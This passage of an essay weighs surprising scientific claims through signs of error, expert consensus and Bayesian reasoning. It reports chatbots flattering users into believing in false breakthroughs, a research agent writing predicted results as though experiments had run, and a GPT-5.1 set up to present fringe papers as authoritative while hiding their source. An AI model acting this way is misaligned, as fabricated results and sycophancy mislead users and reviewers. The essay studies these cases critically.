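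Aaronson admits that a result from Alexander Razborov, a celebrated complexity theorist, deserves more of his attention than the same result from a stranger, but he sees the danger of elitism and considers only the text, not the author's credentials. Three of his ten signs concern presentation. They are that the authors don't use TeX, that they spend pages on standard material, and that they write effusively about the result's philosophical and practical importance. He reasons that someone who had really proved that P differs from NP would not begin by laboriously defining 3-SAT.

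The other seven concern the content. Some authors misunderstand the question. Others promise a proof in the abstract but by the conclusion claim only a method that worked in every case they tried. A paper may ignore all previous work, or go straight into technicalities without a new idea. It may also contradict a known impossibility result. Aaronson once spent four months proving such a result, and could later reject papers that contradicted it without reading them.

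Another sign is that an argument proves too much. A commenter on Aaronson's post who has reviewed many supposed proofs that P differs from NP describes the usual pattern. The author observes that a 3-SAT problem has exponentially many candidate solutions, adds that ruling out each one takes some time, and concludes that no fast algorithm exists. The same reasoning would apply to 2-SAT, a simpler version with a well-known fast algorithm, so the reviewer knows the proof is wrong before finding the faulty step. One author answered that his lemma held for 3-SAT but not for 2-SAT, because 2-SAT has a fast algorithm. That answer is circular, since he was supposed to prove that 3-SAT has none.

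Aaronson's last sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He compares it to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then being told you are in Beijing. Even if you see writing in Chinese, you are more likely to be in Chinatown. He says this sign is the hardest to apply and often decisive.

Experts can disagree about whether a paper shows signs of being wrong, even when the paper is right. In 2002 three computer scientists proved that a computer can quickly determine whether a number is prime. A commenter thought their paper lacked a new idea, built on little earlier work and used weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed on all three points. He saw a big new idea in the paper and a reason nobody had tried that idea before, and he knew the problem had seemed close to a solution. Someone who looked for the same signs but knew less than he did could have rejected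 a correct proof.

Aaronson warns that a paper can show several of the signs and be right, or show none and be wrong. Even the TeX test wrongly flags David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two pioneers of quantum computing. Mathematicians have still recommended the list as a first screen, according to *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible*, which followed failed proofs about P versus NP and the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers.

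Readers can judge manner and credentials without knowing the subject, but these are evidence about the author and only indirectly about the claim. The signs in the content bear on the argument itself, and an author cannot remove them by rewriting the paper. Recognizing them requires knowledge of the subject. For example, a school board could count the capital letters in a paper without knowing that 2-SAT is easy. A language model does know that, so it has less excuse than most readers for relying on manner.

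An AI should also weigh the content signs carefully when a claim contradicts a belief rather than a theorem. A paper that contradicts a proved impossibility result must be wrong, provided the earlier proof is sound, but the 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 contradicted only an unproved hypothesis.

### Advice for people who believe they have made a discovery

Some people now claim scientific breakthroughs that they developed with chatbots, and *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* lists the signs of such a case. A model has confirmed the breakthrough in a conversation of more than eight turns, or with its memory of earlier chats switched on. The person has published no peer-reviewed research in the area, which is often physics, mathematics, AI or consciousness. The work repeatedly uses words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence", along with newly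 coined terms. The model may have praised the person's brilliance, or claimed that their doubts only show how sound the idea is.

Most of these signs concern the conversation and the person, and eggsyntax treats them as a reason to check the idea, not to reject it. A model's involvement does not count against an idea either, because the idea's validity depends on its content and how that content matches the world.

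The first check takes a few minutes. The person decides in advance how much weight to give the answer, then opens a session with a leading model that has never been shown the idea, ideally from a new account. They attach a document with the key evidence and paste in a prompt that leaves out whose work it is. In it, they ask for a summary, an assessment of validity and novelty, and a check of the mathematics. They also note that some people do interesting research with language models and others have been fooled, and ask which this is. They tell the model to consider several hypotheses and give each a probability. A long discussion afterwards can make the check unreliable, because the new model may become sycophantic too.

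If the idea survives, the person states a specific, quantitative hypothesis and designs an experiment that could disprove it. Before running the experiment, they preregister it by publicly recording what the hypothesis predicts and how they will analyse the data. This prevents them from deciding afterwards that they had expected whatever happened. If the experiment is too expensive, they should narrow the hypothesis until they can afford to test it. These steps don't apply to pure mathematics.

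Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that much good science has no such hypothesis. Researchers make observations, fit curves to data and build instruments. A theorist can do valuable work by deriving the accepted theory's predictions more simply, or by proposing an experiment for others to run. Steiner would ask instead whether the person knows the state of the art in the field and has worked to make the idea useful to other scientists. Preregistration can still help an underdog, because it lets sceptics see a result's value without much effort.

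Eggsyntax mostly agreed but kept the advice, fearing that readers who had been fooled would think they were among the exceptions. That is a good reason to give the advice to a person checking their own idea, but not for a model to use preregistration as a test of other people's claims. The biologist who measured CXCL10 had no hypothesis to register because the drop in the gene's activity was a surprise. A model that demanded a preregistered prediction would have dismissed the finding simply for lacking one.

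### Sending a claim to the wrong expert

After writing about using AI on a publishable physics problem, the blogger 4gravitons, a former physicist who now works as a science journalist, received breakthroughs from readers. *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (4gravitons, October 2026) argues that the readers' choice of recipient counts against their claims. Scientists specialise so narrowly that only a few people can evaluate any given idea, and those people write the papers about it. Anyone who reads the papers knows their names, so a person who sends the idea to someone else has probably not read the papers and is more likely to have been taken in by nonsense.

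The inference is reasonable, but some people who write to the wrong expert may have tried the right ones first and heard nothing back. Under Aaronson's 2008 post, a commenter with five published physics papers reported that almost no academics reply to letters from a stranger.

An author's choice to send a claim to a language model is almost no evidence of the author's expertise, because specialists and cranks send their work to the same chatbot. The model can check whether the author knows the relevant papers by naming the closest existing result and asking how the new claim differs.

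### Why polish has lost its value

Before language models, a careless manuscript was a reasonable warning sign. Brown, an astronomer at Monash University, argued that anyone who spends months or years on meticulous science would also proofread the paper and make decent figures. When Ermanno Borra and Eric Trottier announced signals "probably" from extraterrestrial intelligence, blurry graphs and captions on a different page from their figures first made Brown wary. Reading further, he found that the results depended on a mathematical method notorious for picking up artefacts.

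The sign worked because polish took effort, and people who took care over their prose tended to take care over their data. People can now get the polish from a model whether or not they took care over the data. If AI tools typeset nearly every manuscript, right and wrong manuscripts become equally unlikely to lack TeX, and the likelihood ratio rises from 1/20 to 1. The generator's inventor could ask a chatbot to make the letter sober and professional. The letter would still contain all three false statements, but its score on Baez's index would drop from 68 to −2.

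A paper can look professional even if its experiments were never run. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a research agent out of two DeepSeek models. Given a few keywords, it searched the literature, chose an idea, designed experiments and wrote a paper in the official template of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. It also looked up its references and deleted those it could not verify. Running the experiments would have taken too long, so the agent predicted the results and wrote those up instead. Li and colleagues describe the papers as visually and structurally indistinguishable from human ones.

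AI has also created a few new surface signs. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, will suspend authors for a year if a submission contains clear evidence of unchecked model output. Examples include citations of nonexistent papers and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. These mistakes are good evidence against a paper because they show that nobody read the manuscript closely. Their absence is only weak evidence in its favor, since an agent can check its own references.

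### Limits on volume and tests of understanding

ArXiv's volunteer moderators had long relied on papers taking time to write. They used to step in only when someone submitted far more than a person could plausibly produce (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October arXiv temporarily limited everyone to two submissions a month while it improves its moderation tools.

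Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors are responsible for a large number of low-quality papers, which delay everyone else's by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). ArXiv had already tightened its rules on credentials in January 2026, when it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. Before then, an academic email address was enough.

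The cap rations attention without any assessment of the claims, so a careful researcher with three good results in a month has to wait just as someone with three bad ones does. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to volunteers' available hours, and that even rejected papers count towards it. telescoper (2026) points out that large collaborations can easily get around it by taking turns to submit, since it applies only to the person who submits.

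STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, chose to test the authors because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. The conference had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list shows 1,665.

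The new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. STOC requires every listed author to be human and to disclose any substantial use of AI. Authors must also send a 20-to-30-minute video in which one of them appears on screen and explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, they may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. The instructions also allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

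This makes sense for a conference, where people come to hear authors explain their work and answer questions, but it is less useful as a test of truth. Before AI, someone who had a correct proof of a hard theorem almost always understood it, so a muddled explanation was strong evidence of an error. Now an author can have a correct proof that a model found and be unable to explain it. If the user with the forty-page manuscript cannot explain the argument, that lowers the odds that it is right, but by less than it would have a few years ago.

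### How models respond to names and style

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judges a paper by its author. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to assess ten recent *PNAS* articles, in fields from statistics to neuroscience, first as an editor and then as a specialist reviewer. They kept the text the same but varied the author's name and university, using 40 invented names and four real universities: Harvard, Stanford and a much less prestigious public university in the same state as each. Repeating every combination 50 times, and adding versions without an author, produced 402,500 responses.

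The model scored papers from the less prestigious universities about 1.0 per cent lower for quality as editor and 0.6 per cent lower as reviewer. As reviewer, it recommended rejecting 7.2 per cent of them, compared with a baseline of 6.7 per cent, but this difference was statistically fragile. Naming an author at all had a larger effect, cutting rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points. Gender and race changed quality scores by at most 0.3 per cent on average. However, women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and that result held after correction for the number of tests.

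These effects are small, and they come from one old model reading good papers that a journal had already published. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline manuscripts, which they did not test. They also cite an audit of nine models on machine-learning papers, which found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions.

An affiliation can be a legitimate part of a prior, because some laboratories have better track records. But the model was given the whole paper, which was identical each time. Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations before a model reads a manuscript, though that may not be enough for well-known work. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten articles from the text alone, so the researchers had to alter titles and abstracts before they could begin.

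Style had a bigger effect than prestige when Li and colleagues had a model review their agent's papers. They collected 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had the agent write papers from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 played the reviewers, the authors responding to the reviews, and the chair. It accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6 out of 10.

| | Human-written papers | Model-written papers |
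|---|---|---|
| Average score from DeepSeek-R1 | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted by DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 78% |
| Preferred by DeepSeek-R1 in pairs on the same topic | 26% | 66% |
| Preferred by human judges in 15 of those pairs | 56.7% | 33.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 thus accepted more than three quarters of a set of papers whose experiments never took place. When used as reviewers, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same preference. The comparison with human judges is weaker evidence, because it covers only 15 pairs, and Li and colleagues picked those with the largest gaps in the model's scores. The reviewer did better than chance in a separate trial on 100 human-written papers, half of which ICLR had accepted, predicting the conference's decision 73.7 per cent of the time.

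To test whether style was responsible, Li and colleagues had a model reword human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. After the model had reworded 40 per cent of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase nearly as large as the gap between human-written and model-written papers.

The reviewer also seemed to penalise candour. Human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts used more negative words, which are common in work on risks, bias and limitations. Model-written papers, whose tone stayed positive throughout, scored higher when they used more of those words. If a model judges the biologist's CXCL10 report the same way, admitting that someone may have swapped the labels could lower its score, while a confident tone would help the paper on the generator.

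## Deferring to expert consensus

A paper's affiliation with a good university is weak evidence that the paper is right. Agreement among nearly all the specialists in a field is much stronger evidence, and on the deferential view, a model should report that agreement instead of forming its own opinion.

### Why it can be rational not to think for oneself

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer, though few have read the studies. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asks whether such beliefs are irrational. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of his own, but not for all of them in one lifetime. He argues that a layman has good reason to believe a claim if he has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. The layman's evidence is about the expert, for instance that she has studied the question for years. If people rely on one another in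 a chain, someone in it must have evidence about the claim itself.

Hardwig argues that, contrary to Kant's advice, a rational person must sometimes refuse to think for himself. A talented person could think for himself on some subjects, but anyone who tried to do so on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layman may still raise objections, but only the experts understand their methods well enough to tell whether an objection is good. He may have to accept that his objection isn't good, even though it still seems good to him.

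Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 events involving a short-lived particle. The team needed about 50 person-years to build the equipment and perhaps 50 more to collect the data, and one of the groups that analysed the data spent another 60. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Nobody could know the paper's result if that required having checked everything behind it.

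Hardwig allows exceptions. A layman can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. When the best experts disagree, the layman should suspend belief if he can.

In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, the historian Naomi Oreskes gives two reasons to trust scientific consensus. First, scientists resemble plumbers, whom people trust because they do one kind of work all day and mostly succeed at it. Scientists' work is studying the world, and it has produced medicines and successful predictions. Second, referees question a paper before publication, audiences question it at conferences, and other scientists find its mistakes when they try to build on it, so no one person's biases decide the outcome. Individual scientists may be stupid or corrupt, and Oreskes would check their track records and funding just as she would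 check a plumber's references. Her argument therefore supports trusting claims that have survived scrutiny by other scientists much more than it supports trusting a lone professor with a new idea or a physicist who talks about vaccines.

### Choosing between experts

A layperson who wants to defer may find that two experts disagree. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five sources of evidence that could help the layperson choose between them: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts' expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

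A layman usually can't check the technical premises of experts' arguments, so the arguments are of limited help in deciding whom to trust. He can notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign that the first has greater expertise, but warns that quick, smooth replies may only show that someone is a practised debater. His warning also applies to language models, which nearly always reply quickly and smoothly.

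Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust, and that a layman can judge them without becoming an expert. Only someone with special knowledge can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A layman can check old predictions the same way, and experts whose predictions were right can then vouch for others. In practice, laymen seldom have the records, and Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic about whether novices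 can reliably choose between rival experts.

### When agreement is evidence

Counting the experts on each side can be a poor way to settle a dispute. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

The likelihood ratio makes this precise. If a first expert already accepts a claim, the agreement of a second multiplies the odds by

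P(second agrees, given that the first does and the claim is true) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first does and the claim is false)

If a follower is just as likely to repeat the first expert's opinion when it is false as when it is true, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. This holds even if he repeats the opinion only 40 per cent of the time.

Textbooks state that viral RNA raises the activity of CXCL10. Suppose the odds that this is true start out even, and that an immunologist who has tested such a statement accepts it 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent if it is false. Acceptance is then four times as likely if the statement is true.

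| Who accepts the statement | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| One immunologist | 4 | 80% |
| The same one, and 99 who repeat what she wrote | 4 | 80% |
| Two who tested it independently | 16 | 94% |
| One, and 99 who each check a little | about 840 | 99.9% |

In the last row, each of the 99 agrees with the first immunologist 95 per cent of the time if she is right and 90 per cent if she is wrong, and they make their small checks independently of one another. Together the hundred provide slightly less evidence than five immunologists who each tested the statement from scratch. That is little evidence from a hundred experts, but far more than if the 99 had only repeated the first immunologist's view.

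In a count of opinions found in text, a thousand web pages that copy one textbook are one source. Asking the same model a hundred times is also mostly repetition, because every copy was trained on the same pages.

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, objects that independence is the wrong thing to look for. Scientists who argue with one another and divide up the work often reach better conclusions than isolated ones, even though their opinions become dependent. Goldman's view is closer to Miller's than it may sound, because he gives some credit to an expert who listens critically before agreeing. Instead of looking for independence, Miller asks what best explains the agreement. Experts may agree because they know the answer, but also because they were lucky, share a bias, or decided to present a united view.

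Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation for an expert consensus when three conditions are all met. The experts must share standards of evidence and basic concepts, or they may only seem to agree. Several different lines of evidence must appear to support the conclusion. The experts must also be socially diverse.

Miller defends the diversity condition with a thought experiment. Suppose population studies, chemical analyses and other research all indicate that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. The evidence seems varied and consistent, but then it comes out that tobacco companies paid for all of it. Nothing in the studies has changed, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of why they agree.

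The three conditions are matters of degree, and conservation of energy meets them about as well as any principle can. Physicists, chemists and engineers in rival countries and companies rely on it every day, and any of them would become famous by refuting it. A model can justifiably reject the perpetual motion generator based on that consensus.

### A model that reads the wrong papers

Whether a model can recognise a consensus is a separate question. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, set out to show how easily someone could make a model present fringe science as established. Two physicists in the group chose ten papers on each of two subjects from viXra, a server for "alternative" work. One subject was the fine structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism and no accepted theory predicts.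 The other was gravitational waves, which physicists have predicted and detected.

The group uploaded each set to a custom version of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, without retraining the model. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and writing the instructions took a few more.

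Two experts then marked the answers out of ten. On the six questions about gravitational waves, standard GPT-5.1 averaged 7.9 and the fringe version 1.4. The fringe version accepted that LIGO, the best-known detector, had recorded real signals, but denied that they were ripples in spacetime. On the other subject, the fringe version derived the fine structure constant from ways of packing spheres and from the Madelung constant, a number used to describe crystals, and both experts gave those answers zero. Standard GPT-5.1 replied that there was no known connection between the two constants, and the experts gave it a 7 and an 8.

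Collins and colleagues had told the model to ignore mainstream physics, so its low marks show that it follows instructions, not that it would choose viXra on its own. They tested no members of the public, although the non-physicists in the group could not tell the good answers from the bad without help. The demonstration does establish that a model can defer to whatever documents a user gives it, even though ten uploaded papers that agree do not amount to a consensus.

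Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, argues that professional scientists know which papers not to read. They learn this by talking face to face with colleagues over many years, and it lets them reject fringe work without much deliberation. A model has only the text, and it usually gives mainstream answers because mainstream writing outweighs the rest on technical subjects. A change in what people post online could therefore change its answers.

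His group also asked a set of models to write up a fictitious LIGO discovery of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole merging with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Only one or two of the models noticed that the neutron star was too heavy, since the limit is about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy system, because the frequency would be too low. Newer models may well do better, but anyone who had spent time around the experiment would have seen that last problem at once.

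If Collins is right, text is a biased record of what experts think. Physicists who ignore a paper leave no rebuttal for a model to learn from, so on some fringe topics believers may have written nearly all the text. Yet GPT-5.1 handled such topics well. For example, it answered correctly about the fine structure constant and crystal lattices, though few mainstream physicists can have written about the two together. It can presumably infer a good deal from which journals publish a theory and who cites it. Or it may answer "no known connection" whenever a link sounds odd, which would lead it to dismiss odd links that are real.

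### Claims on which there is no consensus

Experts can't have a settled opinion on something they haven't seen. The consensus on P versus NP, or on how CXCL10 normally behaves, gives a model a prior, but someone still has to look at the user's proof or the biologist's data. Hardwig's advice to suspend belief is sound here, though it won't help the biologist decide what to do next.

It can be hard to tell from publications how much experts agree. Miller describes a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation. Leading geneticists disagreed privately about safe doses but presented a united front in the report, partly because they feared that physicists would take over the subject. A model that read only the report would have overestimated how much they agreed. A model can also underestimate agreement when a few dissenters publish a great deal.

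### Continental drift

The usual example of a mistaken consensus is the rejection of continental drift. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. He cited coastlines that fit together, similar fossils and rocks on opposite sides of oceans, and traces of ancient climates that didn't match their present latitudes. The older theory, that mountains and ocean basins formed as the Earth cooled and shrank, was already failing. Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift* that the folded rocks of the Alps and the Appalachians would have required an impossible amount of shrinking, and that physicists had discovered that radioactivity produces heat inside the Earth.

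Wegener's case also had weaknesses. According to *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2013), his only geophysical proof was an apparent change in Greenland's longitude, which turned out to be a measurement error. He also proposed that the continents ploughed through the ocean floor, a mechanism that did not work. In 1922 a reviewer named Lake complained that Wegener was "not seeking the truth" but "advocating a cause", in a passage reprinted in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*.

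Several geologists proposed mechanisms for continental drift, so Oreskes rejects the common claim that geologists dismissed it because nobody could explain what moved the continents. Arthur Holmes in Britain suggested that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the continents, and that these currents carry the continents along. Earth scientists now generally accept that idea. American geologists remained hostile partly because they thought a good scientist should weigh several hypotheses, and Wegener seemed to have started from his conclusion. Drift conflicted with their model of how the crust floats, which had made very precise predictions across the United States. Drift also made it harder to interpret the past as they did, by assuming that it had worked like the present.

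In 1933 the geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis explained the fossils differently, proposing that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain, but American geologists widely accepted the idea. In 1937 the South African Alexander du Toit published a thorough book in favour of drift, which made little impression in America.

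In the 1950s, British geophysicists found new evidence in the magnetism of old rocks, which showed that either the continents or the magnetic poles had moved. By the end of the decade, comparisons between India and Australia suggested that the continents had. Researchers then tested a prediction that could have failed. If new sea floor forms at ridges and spreads outwards while the Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses, the floor should have parallel stripes of alternating magnetism. Measurements had confirmed the stripes by 1966, and by the early 1970s plate tectonics, which includes continental drift, was the unifying theory of the earth sciences.

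In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, Fano and Macchia use Bayes' rule to argue that the earlier rejection of continental drift was unreasonable. They estimate that the evidence from ancient climates had a probability of about 0.9 if the continents had moved and 0.1 if they had not, and they give the same figures for the fossils and for the matching rocks. Each likelihood ratio is 9, so the three together multiply the odds by 729. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 99 in favour of drift would have ended at about 7 to 1, before considering the evidence against it.

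The result depends heavily on the 0.1. Geologists who believed in land bridges did not find the fossils surprising. If rival explanations raise that figure to 0.5 for all three kinds of evidence, the combined ratio falls from 729 to about 6, and the final probability falls from 88 per cent to less than 6 per cent. The three kinds may also overlap, since fossil plants are evidence of climate as well as of a land connection. It was therefore reasonable not to accept drift in the 1920s, but unreasonable to dismiss it as bad science. By 1937, Holmes's mechanism was in print and invented land bridges were the only other explanation for the fossils, so the refusal to take drift seriously looks like reflexive orthodoxy.

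A careful layman might have done better than the American geologists by consulting a wider range of experts. European geologists were less hostile to drift, and Reginald Daly, one of its strongest defenders, was a professor at Harvard. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds that few North Americans worked on the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the evidence lay. The American consensus therefore lacked the diversity that Miller requires, and Hardwig's rule for cases where experts disagree would have been to suspend belief. These shortcomings are easier to spot, though, now that everyone knows who was right.

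### The deferentist's reply

A defender of deference can accept all this and still argue that rejecting expert opinion would have worked out worse overall. A layman in 1930 who rejected it whenever an outsider had a striking theory would have been right about continental drift but wrong about many other things. Geophysicists and geologists themselves eventually found the evidence and changed their minds, helped by the few colleagues who had kept the idea alive.

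Deferring to experts is hard to beat when they are usually right. Suppose the experts are right on 95 questions out of 100, and a model overrules them on ten. To do as well as someone who always defers, the model has to correct all five of their mistakes. If it corrects only four, it also replaces six right answers with wrong ones, and ends up with 93 right answers instead of 95. Pointing to famous expert mistakes doesn't help the model unless it can recognise the next one in advance.

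This is a good argument against overruling experts on a hunch. However, a judge who always defers will miss every discovery until the experts have accepted it, and American geologists took about half a century to accept one. The argument also holds only if the judge knows less than the experts, as the models that wrote up an impossible neutron star did. But the models that found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT in October 2026 had a machine-checked proof, so they had no reason to defer to the many theorists who believed that no such algorithm existed.

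## Weighing evidence without sorting claims into science and pseudoscience

A machine-checked proof can outweigh the opinion of a whole field, but an inventor's enthusiastic letter cannot. Deferring to experts offers no rule for telling these cases apart. Laudan advised people to judge each claim by its evidence but left open how to weigh that evidence. A Bayesian multiplies the claim's prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, without having to decide whether the claim is science. Expert opinion and the author's track record still matter, but only because they change the prior odds or the likelihood ratio.

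The same rule therefore covers a surprising laboratory result and a perpetual motion machine. Suppose that one in ten surprises like the CXCL10 reading turns out to be real, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The biologist repeats the experiment with fresh cells and new labels, and the gene's activity falls again. If a second fall is fifty times more likely with a real effect than with an artefact, the odds become 50 to 9, a probability of about 85 per cent. If the prior probability that the perpetual motion machine works is one in a billion, evidence of the same strength raises it only to about one in twenty million.

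### From Hume to a slogan

People often summarise this position as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan made that wording famous in 1980, two years after the sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote nearly the same thing about paranormal claims. The idea goes back at least to David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748), which argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. If someone told Hume that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that this had happened or that the witness was lying or mistaken.

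The odds form of Bayes' rule makes the slogan precise. Evidence makes a claim more probable than not exactly when

likelihood ratio > odds against the claim

A claim with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 9,999 to become more likely than not. Even a routine table of temperatures can be enough if such readings would hardly ever occur were the claim false.

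Richard Price, who had published Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes's death, objected to Hume in 1767 that people rightly believe reports of very improbable events all the time. Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 47,291 won a lottery with 100,000 tickets. The odds against that ticket were 99,999 to 1, yet readers believe the report, and they are right to even if the newspaper misprints one winning number in a hundred. A misprint could show any of the 99,999 losing numbers, so the chance that the newspaper would misprint the winning number as 47,291 is about one in ten million. The report therefore raises the probability that 47,291 won from 1 in 100,000 to 99 per cent.

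The case is different if a friend who holds ticket 47,291 phones to say it won, and this friend makes that claim as a joke after one in every hundred losing draws. The prior is the same, but the false reports now all name the same number, so the probability that the ticket won stays at about 0.1 per cent. An inventor's errors are more like the friend's joke than the newspaper's misprints, because they tend to favour the result the inventor hopes for.

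### How much a report can prove

A model judging a claim usually has only a report, such as a user's description or a paper. Let *e* be the probability that a false claim would produce such a report, whether through error, fraud or luck. Then

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the claim is true) ÷ *e* ≤ 1 ÷ *e*

because no probability can exceed 1.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and *e*, the probability of getting the report if the claim is false, is 1 in 100. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is at most 100, so the posterior odds are at most 100 to 9,999, a probability of about 1 per cent. Better graphs or more pages of data raise this limit only if they make the report harder to get from a false claim.

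A model's own reading of a proof has the same limit. Suppose the prior probability that the forty-page P versus NP manuscript is correct is 1 in 10,000, and the model misses the fatal error in one out of twenty wrong proofs. If it finds no error in the manuscript, the probability that the proof is correct rises to at most 0.2 per cent, so "I found no error" does not mean that the proof is probably correct.

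Estimating *e* also means asking what else the author tried. There are so many formulas made from π and a few whole numbers that a patient search will almost certainly find one that gives 137.036, the inverse of the fine structure constant. After such a search, *e* is close to 1, and the match provides almost no evidence.

Independent checks can lower *e*. If two laboratories would each wrongly confirm a false claim one time in 100, and their errors are independent, both would do so only one time in 10,000. The table again starts from a prior of 1 in 10,000.

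| Evidence | *e* | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| Two independent reports | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Three independent reports | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| Any number of reports that could share one fault | at least 1 in 500 | 4.8% |

In the last row, there is a 1 in 500 chance of a fault that would produce all the reports by itself, such as a mislabelled chemical that every laboratory bought from the same supplier. Repeating the experiment a hundred times with that chemical would support the claim less than repeating it once with the chemical from another supplier.

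### Telepathy and the possibility of error

The physicist E. T. Jaynes showed how much this matters in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, part of chapter 5 of his book *Probability Theory*. In experiments that Soal and Bateman published in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to guess which of five cards another person had picked. Out of 37,100 guesses, she would be expected to get about 7,420 right by luck, with a standard deviation of 77, but she got 9,410 right. The LessWrong post *miracles and why not to believe them* puts the probability of getting that score by luck at about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁹.

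If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, Stewart's results would make telepathy practically certain under almost any prior. Jaynes still did not believe in it, because he thought several other explanations were each more probable. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, left out Stewart's bad days or invented the data, or Stewart might have used a small mirror that nobody noticed. Jaynes called all of these "deception", including the honest mistakes.

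Jaynes gave telepathy prior odds of about one to ten billion. If deception of every kind has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and is about as likely as telepathy to produce Stewart's score, deception remains about ten million times as probable as telepathy after the score is taken into account.

| Explanation | Before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 99.9% | practically 0 |
| Deception or error | 0.1% | 99.99999% |
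| Telepathy | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |

Telepathy and deception both became a thousand times more probable, but deception was so much more probable to begin with that it gained nearly all the probability that luck lost. Here *e* is about 1 in 1,000, so the likelihood ratio for telepathy cannot exceed 1,000. A million more guesses under the same conditions would not raise that limit. Jaynes concluded that advocates of telepathy will persuade scientists only by making deception less probable than telepathy, and that sensational scores hurt their case.

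Jaynes had faced this kind of doubt himself when he and his student G. L. Bretthorst developed a method for estimating frequencies in signals that gave orders of magnitude better resolution than the usual one. Jaynes thought other researchers would have accepted a 50 per cent improvement at once, but they found it easier to believe that he and Bretthorst were charlatans. The two then gave away their programs so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves, and it won acceptance. These tests lowered *e* because Jaynes and Bretthorst had no control over the data.

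### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In *ed jaynes outta control*, Gelman (2017) expresses amazement at Jaynes's claim that a reported experiment turns out to be wrong only about once a decade. If that were true, *e* would be tiny for almost any published measurement, and one good paper could overturn a law of physics. Physicists did not treat the 2011 OPERA result as sufficient to do so.

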